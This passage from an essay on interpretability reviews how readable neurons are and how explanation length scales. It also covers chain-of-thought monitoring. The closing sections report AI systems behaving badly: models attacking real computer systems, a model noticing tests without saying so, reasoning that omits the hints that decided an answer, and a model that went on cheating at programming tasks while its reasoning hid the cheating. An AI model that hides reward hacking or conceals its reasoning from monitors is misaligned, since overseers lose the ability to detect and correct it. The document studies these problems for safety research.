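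Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that the concepts did not make the model useless, but it doesn't show how much they reduced its performance, because the models may differ in many other ways, such as the quality of their data. A fair comparison would need a model with the same size, design and training data, but without the concepts.

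Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects the assumption that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. It reports that capability and interpretability both improved with scale across a thousandfold range of training computation. Both can improve even if interpretable models are less capable than conventional ones at every scale. OpenAI's sparse models also improved in both respects as they grew, yet a dense model could match their capability with a small fraction of the computation.

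It is also uncertain how far the concepts explain the model's choices. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, which is only a quick reaction to the announcement, points out that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its output. This resembles the problem with jointly trained bottleneck models for images, whose concept scores can carry information that their labels don't describe. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives a few examples in which changing a concept's value removed unwanted content, so at least some concepts do affect the output.

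### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

Until recently, most researchers thought that studying the neurons of ordinary networks was a poor way to explain how the networks worked. In a well-known image network, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual theory, called superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

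Early results for language models were discouraging. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the evidence for superposition was misread.

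Cammarata counted the positive and negative values of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, because they can have different functions. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated functions had acquired them in related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

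The essay also describes an improvement in readability without a trade-off. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the old image network were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with design changes that engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The network's size and training data stayed the same. Versions differing 300-fold in size were all readable, though a small one might have a single neuron for cars where a large one had neurons for many kinds of car. If other researchers confirm this, some of the opacity of early networks came from poor design rather than complexity.

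The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary checks, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a signal to include. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, since someone might know what each part of a network does without being able to explain how the parts together produce a particular result.

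Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to people's emotions. A plausible description of a neuron is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron does until someone tests it.

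Cammarata and four colleagues ran such tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in words. A separate model then used each description to tell passages where the neuron fired strongly from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, say, is easy to tell from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

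Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this figure is a share of cases rather than neurons, it isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%.

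Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each part of an explanation based on them would be readable, but the whole could be long.

### How the explanation grows with the model

Sarkar's question is closely related to how much longer explanations get as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studied this in 23 models. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each token increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The study allowed every model the same 2.9% increase and counted how many neurons each had to keep. The table shows the results for four families of dense models, with the growth in parameters calculated from the models' sizes.

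| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

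If each neuron had a perfect ten-word description, reading the descriptions for one token would take about 10 hours for the smallest Gemma model and 200 hours for the largest, at the 238 words a minute Suzuki and Wang assumed. Nobody could use an explanation that long, even if every line made sense. This supports Sarkar's view that a nearly complete account of a larger model has to be longer, so a page of text leaves out more of the model.

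But the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in all four families, so comparing a model's size with the length of an explanation exaggerates how quickly the problem gets worse. Limiting the loss is also a demanding standard, because it covers everything that affects the prediction, including grammar and spelling. Someone who wants to know why a model preferred one answer to another may need only a few of those neurons, as with the quotation marks. The group did not test how many this would take.

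### Whether looking inside helps people predict a model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for looking inside a model help an investigator predict its decisions. They trained 720 versions of a language model with 2 billion parameters, each to follow a hidden decision tree. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car, such as its colour and year, and use between one and four of them to decide whether to buy it. An AI investigator saw ten of the model's decisions, worked out a rule, and used it to predict 90 others.

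Some of the models had also learned to produce accurate explanations of their decisions. Prompting these models for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. Other models produced no explanations or confidently worded false ones. The best tools for those models calculated how strongly each fact influenced the decision, much as a saliency map does for pixels. They raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, or about three or four more correct predictions in 90. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

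The compression argument can't explain these poor results, because every rule was short enough to write on an index card. A brief and faithful explanation existed, but the tools did little to help the investigator find it. Explanation can therefore fall behind because the methods for finding explanations are weak, as well as because the explanations are too long. Weak methods can improve, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the neuron descriptions that Goodfire published later in 2026.

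Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found neurons useful for some practical tasks, such as detecting harmful text by checking whether selected neurons fired. This generally worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A developer who wants a monitor that people can understand may therefore have to accept a less accurate one, even though reading the neurons does not change the language model itself.

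### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and other problems were more urgent. Anthropic's models had sometimes behaved badly, for instance by attacking real computer systems, and investigators needed to know why. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

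Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the original information.

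When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate recovery and doesn't directly reward descriptions that people will understand correctly. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

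Sarkar had listed ways of accepting that full explanation might never come, including building additional models to comment on the original model. The two teams' decisions fit that description quite well. They are evidence that full explanation was too far off to help with current problems, but not that it is impossible, and Goodfire is still pursuing it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarkar's objection to "exoplanations" applies less to this text than to explanations given after the answer, because the model uses the written steps to produce its answer. Writing out the steps also tends to make answers to difficult questions more accurate. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, reports a similar benefit on tabular data, where language models that wrote explanations and used them to make predictions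 were more accurate than standard methods. But Li judges an explanation by how well it matches patterns in the data, so a good one need not show how the model reached its prediction.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to follow. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the best recent evidence for Sarkar's race, although it concerns models' capabilities and training, not just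 their size.

Keeping a model's written reasoning informative can mean giving up some performance. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. At first this reduced cheating and improved the programs, but with more training the model continued to cheat and its reasoning no longer revealed this. The researchers advised developers to avoid strongly optimising the reasoning, and called the performance given up by doing so a "monitorability tax". In December 2025 another OpenAI team found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could perform about as well as a larger one and be easier to monitor, but required more computation.

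*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Competition may push them to do so, because a model that solves a problem without writing out the steps produces fewer tokens and so costs less to run.
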